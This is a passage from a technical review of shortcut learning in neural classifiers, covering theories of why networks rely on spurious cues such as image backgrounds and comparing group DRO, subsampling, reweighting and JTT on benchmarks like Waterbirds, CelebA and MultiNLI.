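This argument does not fit easily with the simplicity results. In the example, the maximum-margin classifier uses both features, because two sources of evidence give a wider margin than one. Shah and colleagues' networks used only the simple feature and ended with a much smaller margin than they could have had. The maximum-margin argument can explain why a network gives weight to a cue it doesn't need, but not why it would give no weight at all to a complex core feature.

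Shortcuts also appear to survive when training no longer widens the margin. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) compared cross-entropy with squared error, which has a target score of exactly +1 or −1, so larger scores don't reduce the loss. They proved that, in a linear network, strengthening the spectral decoupling penalty brings the decision boundary toward the one produced by squared error, which can still depend mostly on the shortcut.

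The reason is the spread of the data. Suppose the examples form clusters whose centres lie in unrelated directions. For a cluster that holds a share π of the examples, with its centre at distance d from the origin, the size of the weight that a linear network gives to the cluster's direction is

$$|w| = \frac{\pi\, d}{\sigma^2 + \pi\, d^2},$$

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters. Take a cluster with 95% of the examples and another with 5%, both with d = 1. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83, which are nearly equal. If σ² is 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05. A weight on the small cluster's direction helps only a few examples but adds noise to the scores of all of them, so it is worth less when the data are noisy.

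Lim and colleagues also tested this on a real network, a ResNet-18. Its average accuracy on the balanced Waterbirds test set was about 82% whether it was trained with cross-entropy, squared error or spectral decoupling. They tried only one penalty strength, so better tuning might have helped. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute shortcut learning to the margin alone.

### How predictive a cue is, and how available

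A cue can be highly predictive and still be hard to learn. Hermann and co-workers (2023) separated these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A cue is predictive to the extent that it agrees with the label, and available to the extent that a network learns it easily. According to Lim and colleagues, Hermann's team used synthetic data and varied a cue's availability by changing how much of the image it took up. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had earlier found, as Shah and colleagues describe it, that standard training can increase a network's reliance on features that are already partly readable from an untrained network.

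In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, networks relied on the simple feature because it was more available, meaning easier to learn, even though it was less predictive than the other features. Similarly, the background in Waterbirds is less predictive than the bird, which defines the label, but more available.

Lim and colleagues measure availability with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For every pair of examples, the kernel gives how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. It splits the network's output over the whole dataset into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. In a very wide network with squared error, the remaining error in pattern i after training time t is

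$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0),$$

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the eigenvalue (not the λ of Qiu and colleagues). If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63% of the slower pattern's error remains when the faster one is down to 1%.

Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks on clustered data, the patterns aligned with the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the largest clusters are the ones where the cue and the label agree. The researchers' heat maps for a small convolutional network showed that its top patterns responded to the background in Waterbirds, and in CelebA to the edges of the face or the background instead of the hair.

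Lim and colleagues' availability score measures how well a set of labels lines up with these top patterns. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which give each group the label that the trained network chose for most of its members. On Waterbirds, this meant "waterbird" for waterbirds over water and "landbird" for everything else. The network's predictions were bound to match these labels well, since the researchers derived the labels from those predictions. The availability comparison is more informative, and the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. Lim and colleagues describe the gap as consistent, but it was small. With cross-entropy on Waterbirds, it was 0.015 ± 0.045 over five runs.

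Availability also depends on what the network has already learned. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats in images where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network that started from random parameters relied on colour, while one that had first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many dogs and cats, relied mostly on the animal. Pretraining had made the core feature more available than the shortcut, although the correlation was unchanged.

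Lim and colleagues found two shortcuts in an experiment on Waterbirds, in which they shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters. Early in training, the network classified every image as a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images. They describe this surplus of landbirds as "another shortcut". Later, the network's predictions moved closer to the background rule, which is right for 95%. The network learned the less predictive shortcut first, but the more predictive one had more influence in the end.

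The availability score did not identify the background as a shortcut. It ranked the background below the true labels, because labelling every image "landbird" would match most of those labels. One limitation Lim and colleagues list is that the score can fail to detect a shortcut that a network learns after a stronger one.

### How reliance grows with the correlation

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) varied predictiveness and availability separately. They added a small handwritten digit to the corner of each photograph in CIFAR-10, which has ten object classes. They varied availability by making the digit faint or strong, and predictiveness by matching it to the class in either 15 of every 16 training images or 127 of every 128. The digit was random in the rest. They made similar versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives the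 error rate of a pretrained ResNet-18 on test images where the cue carried no information.

| Cue | Trained without the correlation | Matches in 15 of 16 | Matches in 127 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint digit (CIFAR-10) | 4.1% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Strong digit (CIFAR-10) | 4.3% | 11.5% | 25.3% |
| Background (Waterbirds) | 2.1% | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Gender (CelebA) | 5.9% | 11.3% | 19.4% |

The faint and strong digits are equally predictive, so the difference between the top two rows comes from availability. At the higher correlation, the strong digit added 21 points of error and the faint one about 7. Raising the correlation from 15 in 16 to 127 in 128, which leaves an eighth as many exceptions, also multiplied the added error by 2.3 to 2.9.

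In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the time a network took to learn the core feature hardly changed as the spurious correlation rose, until the correlation passed a threshold and the time increased sharply. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) found something similar in three image datasets: handwritten digits with thick or thin strokes, chest X-rays in which the patient's sex correlated with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), and retinal scans in which artificial noise correlated with a sign of eye disease.

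After ordinary training at a 95% correlation, the models did worse on test sets with the correlation reversed than on sets with it removed. The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 for the digits, from 0.92 to 0.74 for the retinal scans, and from 0.79 to 0.46 for the X-rays, which is worse than guessing.

They then varied the correlation and measured how much several mitigation methods improved on ordinary training when the correlation was reversed in the test data. For digits, the methods made little difference up to a correlation of 85%. At 95% most of them added 5 to 10 points of AUC, and at 98% the best added 25 to 30. For retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. For X-rays, several methods already helped at 70 to 85%.

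The earlier gains on X-rays suggest that no single level of correlation is safe for every task. Detecting effusion is harder than telling digits apart, so a model can rely on even a moderately predictive cue. In the ordinary X-ray model, the features reserved for predicting effusion identified the patient's sex with 85% accuracy and effusion with only 68%.

Two details of the design limit the comparison. Müller and Berens report the gain from mitigation, which only indirectly measures how much ordinary training relies on the cue. Their networks also had to predict the confounder as a second task, using the same image encoder, which may have made the cue more available than in a normal diagnostic model.

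### Where shortcuts sit in the network

A network processes an image in layers. Early layers usually detect edges and textures, and later ones combine them. To find which layers caused the added errors, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks. They trained some blocks on biased images and the rest on clean ones, in parallel, so that each block could adapt to its neighbours.

No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds. The damage from learning the background built up across the blocks before the final layer, and the last of these blocks contributed the largest share, at 35%. The final layer accounted for only 0.4% of the added error when it trained on biased images and all the blocks before it trained on clean ones.

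By contrast, about two-thirds of the added error disappeared when all the earlier blocks trained on biased images and only the final layer trained on clean ones. Much of what a classifier needs to recognise the bird must therefore still be present in features learned from biased data, but a final layer trained on the same data doesn't use it well. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this loss "core feature forgetting", and in all their fine-tuned networks with the stronger correlation, most of it happened in the final layer.

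The layer where networks encoded the cue was less consistent. They encoded the digit watermark in relatively early layers and gender in relatively late ones, and the dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of this variation. Freezing a particular layer or changing its learning rate is therefore unlikely to work as a general remedy.

### How far the explanations agree

In all these accounts, once a cue classifies most of the training examples well, learning the core feature reduces the loss only a little. The problem worsens as the cue becomes more predictive or more available. The accounts differ on why networks keep relying on the shortcut. On the maximum-margin account, they do so because cross-entropy always rewards higher scores, but Lim and colleagues find shortcuts without that reward. Shah and colleagues describe networks that never learn the core feature, while Qiu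 and colleagues' networks learn it if they get enough examples that conflict with the cue. This difference probably comes from the data, since the cues in Shah and colleagues' main experiments are never wrong.

The proofs also cover much simpler cases than the networks people use.

| Source | What the theory covers | What the experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer on stylised data | Synthetic features, digits stacked on photographs |
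| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide networks, two classes, two features | Points in a plane, and image datasets |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two-layer networks after they have learned the cue | Mostly bit strings, with checks on images |
| Lim and colleagues | Linear networks on clustered data | Small networks, and ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | No theory | Four image architectures on three datasets |
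| Müller and Berens | No theory | Digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans |

The effect of correlation strength has the broadest support, because it appears in the bit strings, photographs and medical images. Extreme simplicity bias, where a network ignores the core feature entirely, has the narrowest support. On Waterbirds, ERM classifies 60% of the worst group correctly, whereas a network that used only the background would classify none of it correctly.

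Most of this work also considers only one shortcut and one core feature. Lim and colleagues found their second shortcut by accident, and it was enough to make their own measure misleading. The starvation theorem doesn't require either feature to be the core one, so a strong shortcut could also starve a weaker shortcut, at least until some method suppresses the strong one.

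## How does group distributionally robust optimisation work, and how well?

ERM gives rare groups little weight because it minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Most later work uses the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds.

### From a worst case to a maximum

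Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise its worst loss over a set of possible test distributions. The result depends on which distributions are in the set. Often the set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, but a large set includes implausible distributions, and guarding against them makes the model too cautious.

Group DRO assumes that each group stays as it is and only the groups' shares change. If there are m groups, a possible test distribution is any mixture in which group g has a share q_g, where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such shares is the simplex, written Δ_m. With L_g(θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on group g, the worst case is

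$$\max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it.

In the invented bird example from earlier, the rule that used mostly the background was wrong on 1% of the photographs where bird and background agreed and on 60% of those where they conflicted. If conflicting photographs make up a share s of the test set, the rule's error rate is 1% + 59% × s, which rises steadily to its maximum at s = 1, when every photograph is a conflicting one. Guarding against every possible group shift is therefore the same as guarding against a test set made up entirely of the worst group.

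Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. The finished classifier does not, because it sees only the photograph.

### The algorithm

Computing every group's loss over the whole dataset before each training step would be too slow on large datasets. An earlier algorithm estimated the losses as it went and trained on whichever group had the worst average, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats these steps:

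1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where η_q is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Move the model's parameters a small step down the gradient of ℓ, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Steps 3 and 4 are an exponentiated-gradient update, which raises the weights of groups with high losses while keeping every weight positive. Step 5 is ordinary gradient descent except for the factor q_g. Training therefore adjusts the weights to increase the weighted loss and the model to reduce it.

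Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, the step size is 0.5, and the sampled example has a loss of 2. The multiplier is e^(0.5 × 2), or about 2.718.

| | Sampled group | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After multiplying | 0.680 | 0.25 |
| After dividing by the sum (1.430) | 0.475 | 0.175 |

The model's next step is therefore almost twice as long as it would have been with equal weights. If the next example comes from another group and has a loss of only 0.1, that group's weight rises from 0.175 to 0.182, and the first group's falls to 0.471. A smaller step size for the weights makes them change less after each example. With a step size of 0.1, the loss of 2 would have raised the first group's weight only to 0.289.

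The multiplications accumulate, so a group with persistently high losses ends up with most of the weight until the model improves on it and another group has the highest loss. In practice, the researchers process examples in batches, and training time differs by less than 5% from that of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, which means that between any two parameter settings it never rises above the straight line joining the losses at those settings. After T steps, the expected gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the best possible one is at most

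$$\frac{2\sqrt{10}\; m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{M^2 \ln m + R^2 G^2},$$

where R, G and M are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Four times as many steps halve this bound. It also grows slightly faster than the number of groups, which doubles with every additional two-valued cue. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the case for the algorithm rests on experiments.

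### When every training example fits

If a network fits all its training examples almost perfectly, every group's training loss is close to zero, and so are the average loss and the highest group loss. An ERM model that has memorised the rare examples is therefore already nearly optimal under group DRO.

With default settings, group DRO and ERM both reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in training. On new examples, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ERM's, and 66.4% on MultiNLI, against 65.7% for ERM. On Waterbirds, it was 76.9%, against 60.0% for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly here, which doesn't fit the Waterbirds result well. Many networks can fit the same training images perfectly, and the group weights may influence which one training produces.

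Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in some settings the weights have no such influence. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. One training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i q_i\, x_i\, (\theta_t \cdot x_i - y_i),$$

where x_i is an example, y_i its label and q_i its current weight. The weights change how far the parameters move along each x_i, but every movement is still some combination of the same x_i. If the examples are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end at the same model, whether the weights are fixed or change as in group DRO.

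To illustrate this, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The proof extends to extremely wide networks, provided that the group weights converge to positive values. The researchers also show that a penalty on the parameters doesn't change the outcome much unless it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

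The ResNet-50 in the Waterbirds experiments is not extremely wide in this sense, and its training stopped after 300 passes, so the theorem doesn't rule out the 76.9%. But a similar argument applies to the maximum-margin classifier from the fence-post example. The margin conditions require a certain score for each photograph, however much the photograph counts in the loss. Even if the waterbird on land were counted a hundred times, the classifier would still give the bird, the background and the fence post a weight of ⅓ each.

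### Strong penalties and early stopping

Group DRO becomes useful when the network cannot fit every training example, because the objective then determines which examples the network gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit either by raising the weight-decay penalty from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or by stopping training after one pass through the data for the image datasets and three passes for MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

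| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while group DRO correctly classified 97.5%. The penalty kept training and test accuracy closer together, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Average accuracy with group DRO was slightly higher than with ERM on Waterbirds (96.6% against 95.7%) but 2.3 points lower on CelebA.

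The 63-point difference on Waterbirds exaggerates what group DRO adds, because the strong penalty is a bad setting for ERM. Compared with ERM at its default settings, group DRO with the penalty gained about 25 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA. The best form of regularisation also depends on the network. For BERT on MultiNLI, none of the seven penalty strengths tested helped, but early stopping did.

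Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on waterbirds over land fell by 15.4 points between training and testing, compared with 1.0 point for landbirds over land. Equal training losses can therefore still produce unequal test losses. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a term that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant chosen on validation data. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds about 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Training then has to bring the small group's loss about 0.23 below the large group's before the two count as equal. This adjustment would do nothing under ERM, because in an average the extra terms add up to a constant.

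The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C to 4 overcorrected and lowered accuracy on the large groups. On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.8%. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, so for the same C, the largest and smallest corrections differ by about a fifth as much as on Waterbirds.

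### Is it better than upweighting the rare groups?

A simpler remedy is to upweight the rare groups by a fixed amount, usually by drawing training examples from every group equally often. Unlike in group DRO, the weights don't depend on how well the model performs on each group. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods after tuning the penalty and stopping time for each. They also let group DRO use the size adjustment, but restricted its search to limit the advantage. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation from sampling the test set in brackets.

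| | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, most of group DRO's gain over ERM can be had by simply upweighting rare groups. If the scores are treated as independent, group DRO leads upweighting by about two standard deviations on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, so neither lead is conclusive. On MultiNLI the lead is 12.9 points, or about six standard deviations. Sagawa and colleagues think upweighting overemphasised the rarest group there at the expense of the others.

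Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the group DRO solution, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. If the loss is not convex, there may be no such weights. Their counterexample has two equally common data points and a model with one parameter. A compromise value of that parameter has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a value with a worst-case loss of 1.

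Some simple numbers show why. Let setting A have losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, setting B losses of 1 and 0, and the compromise 0.6 on both. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted losses are

$$A: 1-w, \qquad B: w, \qquad \text{compromise}: 0.6 .$$

One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the compromise. Minimising group DRO's objective does, because 0.6 is less than 1. A convex loss could not produce these numbers, because any setting between A and B would have a loss of 0.5 or less on at least one point. The example proves that the objectives can differ, but not how often they do in real networks.

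### The challenge from subsampling

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested an even simpler method called group subsampling (SUBG). It randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, then trains with ERM. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of 4,795 images, 56 from each of the four groups. They also tested upweighting and added the CivilComments dataset, where the task is to label online comments as toxic or not. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender, race or religion.

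Each method had 50 random combinations of settings, and the researchers ran each combination five times. These are the worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over the runs:

| | ERM | Upweighting | SUBG | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 |
| CelebA | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.0 ± 0.7 |
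| CivilComments | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best mean only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it averages 81.3% and SUBG averages 82.2%. SUBG also took about a seventh as long.

The ERM column is more surprising. With these settings, ERM reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, including batches as small as two images, but did not isolate what caused the improvement. Later papers often report the weaker baseline. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports 62.6% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO, a lead of 28 points. In the table above, the lead is 1.6 points, well within the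 noise. Group DRO's scores vary less from paper to paper. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a generative method for the same problem, lists it at 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, SUBG's mean fell by 1.5 points, group DRO's by 10.3 and upweighting's by 12. This fits the theory, because weighting leaves every example in the training set, and a network that fits them all can learn much the same solution whatever the weights. Discarding examples changes what the network has to fit.

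*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can improve worst-group error for maximum-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. These classifiers set their boundary using the most extreme examples. A large group contains more of them, so it shifts the boundary more than a small group does. Cutting the groups to equal size removes that advantage.

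MultiNLI is the exception to the finding that simple balancing is enough. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that its correlation is too mild to justify discarding most of the data. Only about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model has to learn something else to classify the rest. SUBG keeps about 9,000 of the 206,175 pairs, whereas group DRO can use all of them and give a group extra weight only while its loss is high.

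A large comparison supports the view that MultiNLI poses a different problem. For *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that current methods improve robustness to some kinds of group shift but not others. They class MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, where some values of a feature are rare, rather than a spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues' slightly negative K score for MultiNLI indicates the same. So group DRO most clearly beats simple balancing on the dataset where a shortcut explains the least of the difficulty.

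LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, replied to a different part of Idrissi and colleagues' argument. They studied class balancing, which equalises the labels instead of the groups and so needs no group labels. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against discarding data to balance the classes. LaBonte and colleagues found that this depends on where the rare groups are:

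- On CelebA the only rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Cutting the larger class keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.
- On Waterbirds the larger class, landbirds, contains a rare group of its own. Cutting that class by a factor of 3.3 reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls.

LaBonte and colleagues also found that when the smaller class was upweighted or sampled more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed over long training runs and ended no better than with no balancing. The network had probably memorised the few rare examples it was repeatedly trained on. Careful early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. Idrissi and colleagues had avoided it by using group-labelled validation data to choose when to stop, which LaBonte and colleagues consider unrealistic in many applications.

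Group DRO's performance depends heavily on those validation labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, its mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that plain ERM achieved when they used group labels only to choose its settings.

### When the worst group is a bad guide

A group can have a high loss because its labels are wrong, and extra training cannot fix that. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) built a small example with two groups of 450 points and one of 100, then flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Their linear model could not memorise the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed the highest and group DRO trained on it alone.

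Piratla and colleagues' alternative, common gradient descent (CGD), gives more weight to a group if training on it also lowers the loss on the others. The worst group's test loss was 0.25 with CGD and 0.35 with group DRO. In another example, the best rule for the middle group was a compromise between the best rules for the two outer groups, and one of the outer groups had only two training points. Group DRO split its weight between the outer groups, so half went to those two points, and its worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for CGD. Piratla and colleagues designed these examples to expose group DRO's weakness, so the results don't show how common it is.

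Three species of landbird are mislabelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Some of its errors on the standard benchmark are therefore probably due to wrong labels rather than the background.

Another difficulty is that a group's few training examples may not represent it well. Group DRO allows the groups' shares to change but assumes that each group itself stays the same. Jo and colleagues relax this assumption with a hierarchical ambiguity set, "ambiguity set" being another name for the set of test distributions that the method guards against. At the upper level, the shares can change freely, as in group DRO. At the lower level, each group's distribution can also move by a limited distance

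$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

so a group with few examples can move further. They measure this distance in the features that the network passes to its final layer, not in pixels.

The algorithm adds a step before updating the group weights. After drawing an example, it shifts the example's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they move further than ε_g. It then updates the group weights and the model using the loss on the shifted features. This minimises an upper bound on the true worst case, because some shifted features may not correspond to any real image.

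To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the rarest group between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. In a third dataset, of handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, the researchers rotated the digits in the rarest group by 90 degrees for testing.

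| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical, original | Group DRO, changed | Hierarchical, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

On the original datasets the extension adds about a point at most. Its benefit is in the changed versions, especially CelebA, though even there worst-group accuracy is 18 points lower than before. (Waterbirds appears to get easier after the change only because of the wrong labels. Against the corrected data, group DRO falls from 94.1% to 91.7%.)

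The CelebA test may involve more than a change within one group. After the researchers removed blond men with glasses from the training data, every remaining man with glasses had dark hair. Glasses could therefore have become a second shortcut for hair colour among men. The four groups are defined only by hair colour and gender, so they do not separate people with glasses from people without them.

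### Someone has to name the groups

Group DRO can only equalise losses between groups defined in advance, but the definitions don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels in their CelebA experiment with labels for "wearing lipstick", and added four irrelevant attributes (glasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender in celebrity photographs, so the researchers still had to know roughly what to look for.

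The group labels that group DRO needs are often hard to get. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO and other correction methods on small datasets with very strong correlations, which they consider typical of medical imaging. Labelling groups by hand is often infeasible in such work, and an automated tool that sorts images by which regions influenced the model's prediction had trouble with complex features and very rare groups. Their validation data had the same imbalance as the training data, so it contained too few rare examples to choose settings reliably. Waterbirds has a more balanced validation set, so results on it don't show this difficulty.

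*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing and improving robustness, describes group-conditional DRO, an option when the named groups match the real cues only loosely. This method weights individual examples within each group as well as the groups themselves, so it doesn't have to treat each group as a single unit.

A cue that nobody has labelled is harder for group DRO to handle. Later experiments on UrbanCars create this problem deliberately by giving the method labels for only one of two cues. Suppose that in the bird photographs 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have their wings spread, whatever the background. A rule that looks only at the wings is then right 95% of the time in each of the four groups defined by bird and background. Its worst-group accuracy over those groups is therefore higher than that of the invented rule that looked only at the bird, which was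 right 93% of the time in each.

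## What can be done when nobody has labelled the shortcut?

Several methods try to infer the groups from a model's mistakes, to avoid the labelling that group DRO requires. Another approach trains a network with ERM as usual, then refits only its final layer on a small set of labelled examples.

### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest of the guessing methods, known as JTT. It has three steps:

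1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of passes, T, through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong (the error set).
3. Train a second model on all the data, repeating each example in the error set λ times.

The limit on T matters because a large network that trains for long enough fits every example, which would leave the error set empty.

In the invented set of 1,000 bird photographs, the background agrees with the bird in 950 and conflicts with it in 50. Suppose the first model behaves like the earlier rule that used mostly the background. It gets 30 of the 50 conflicting photographs wrong and about 10 of the other 950. Conflicting photographs make up 5% of the data but about 75% of the error set.

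| | Background agrees | Background conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 950 | 50 |
| First model's mistakes | 10 | 30 |
| Second training set, λ = 20 | 1,140 | 620 |
| Second training set, λ = 46 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Second training set, λ = 100 | 1,940 | 3,020 |

When λ is 46, the background matches the bird half the time, so a rule based only on the background does no better than guessing. The first model's rule would get 34% of the second training set right, while a rule based only on the bird would still get about 93%, as long as its mistakes don't coincide with the first model's. The background still matches the label 65% of the time when λ is 20, but only 39% of the time when λ is 100, which makes the opposite background a useful cue. The best value depends on how many conflicting photographs the first model missed, and they can't be counted without group labels.

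On the real Waterbirds data, Liu and colleagues settled on 60 passes and λ = 100. They then used the group labels to see what the error set contained. Their figures imply about 257 images, divided roughly like this:

| Group | Training images | In the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

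More than half of these mistakes are waterbirds on water, even though the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues think this is because waterbirds are rare in the training data, which is the other shortcut in Waterbirds. Upweighting corrects for both shortcuts. In the second training set, the background matches the bird about 61% of the time instead of 95%, and the share of waterbirds rises from 23% to about 64%.

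Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the full error set and 80.7% without the waterbirds on water. When the researchers swapped every image in the set for a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86.0%. The mix of groups therefore matters much more than which images come from each group.

Keeping the error set fixed also helps. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 50 passes, but 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10. They think the fixed set explains why JTT beats an older method, CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over a fraction of examples, those with the highest current losses. On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO sometimes upweighted as little as 20% of the worst group, while JTT upweighted almost 90% throughout.

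### Training one network to be biased

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train two networks at the same time. Their method, LfF, came from an experiment with coloured digits, in which each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to identify the digit scored 50.3% on images where colour and digit were unrelated, while one trained without the correlation scored 96.4%. A network trained to identify the colour lost almost no accuracy, so the correlation did harm only when the cue was easier to learn than the task.

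When the correlation did harm, the loss on examples that agreed with the cue soon fell almost to zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only later.

LfF exaggerates this difference. If p is the probability that a network gives to the correct label, the first network minimises

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

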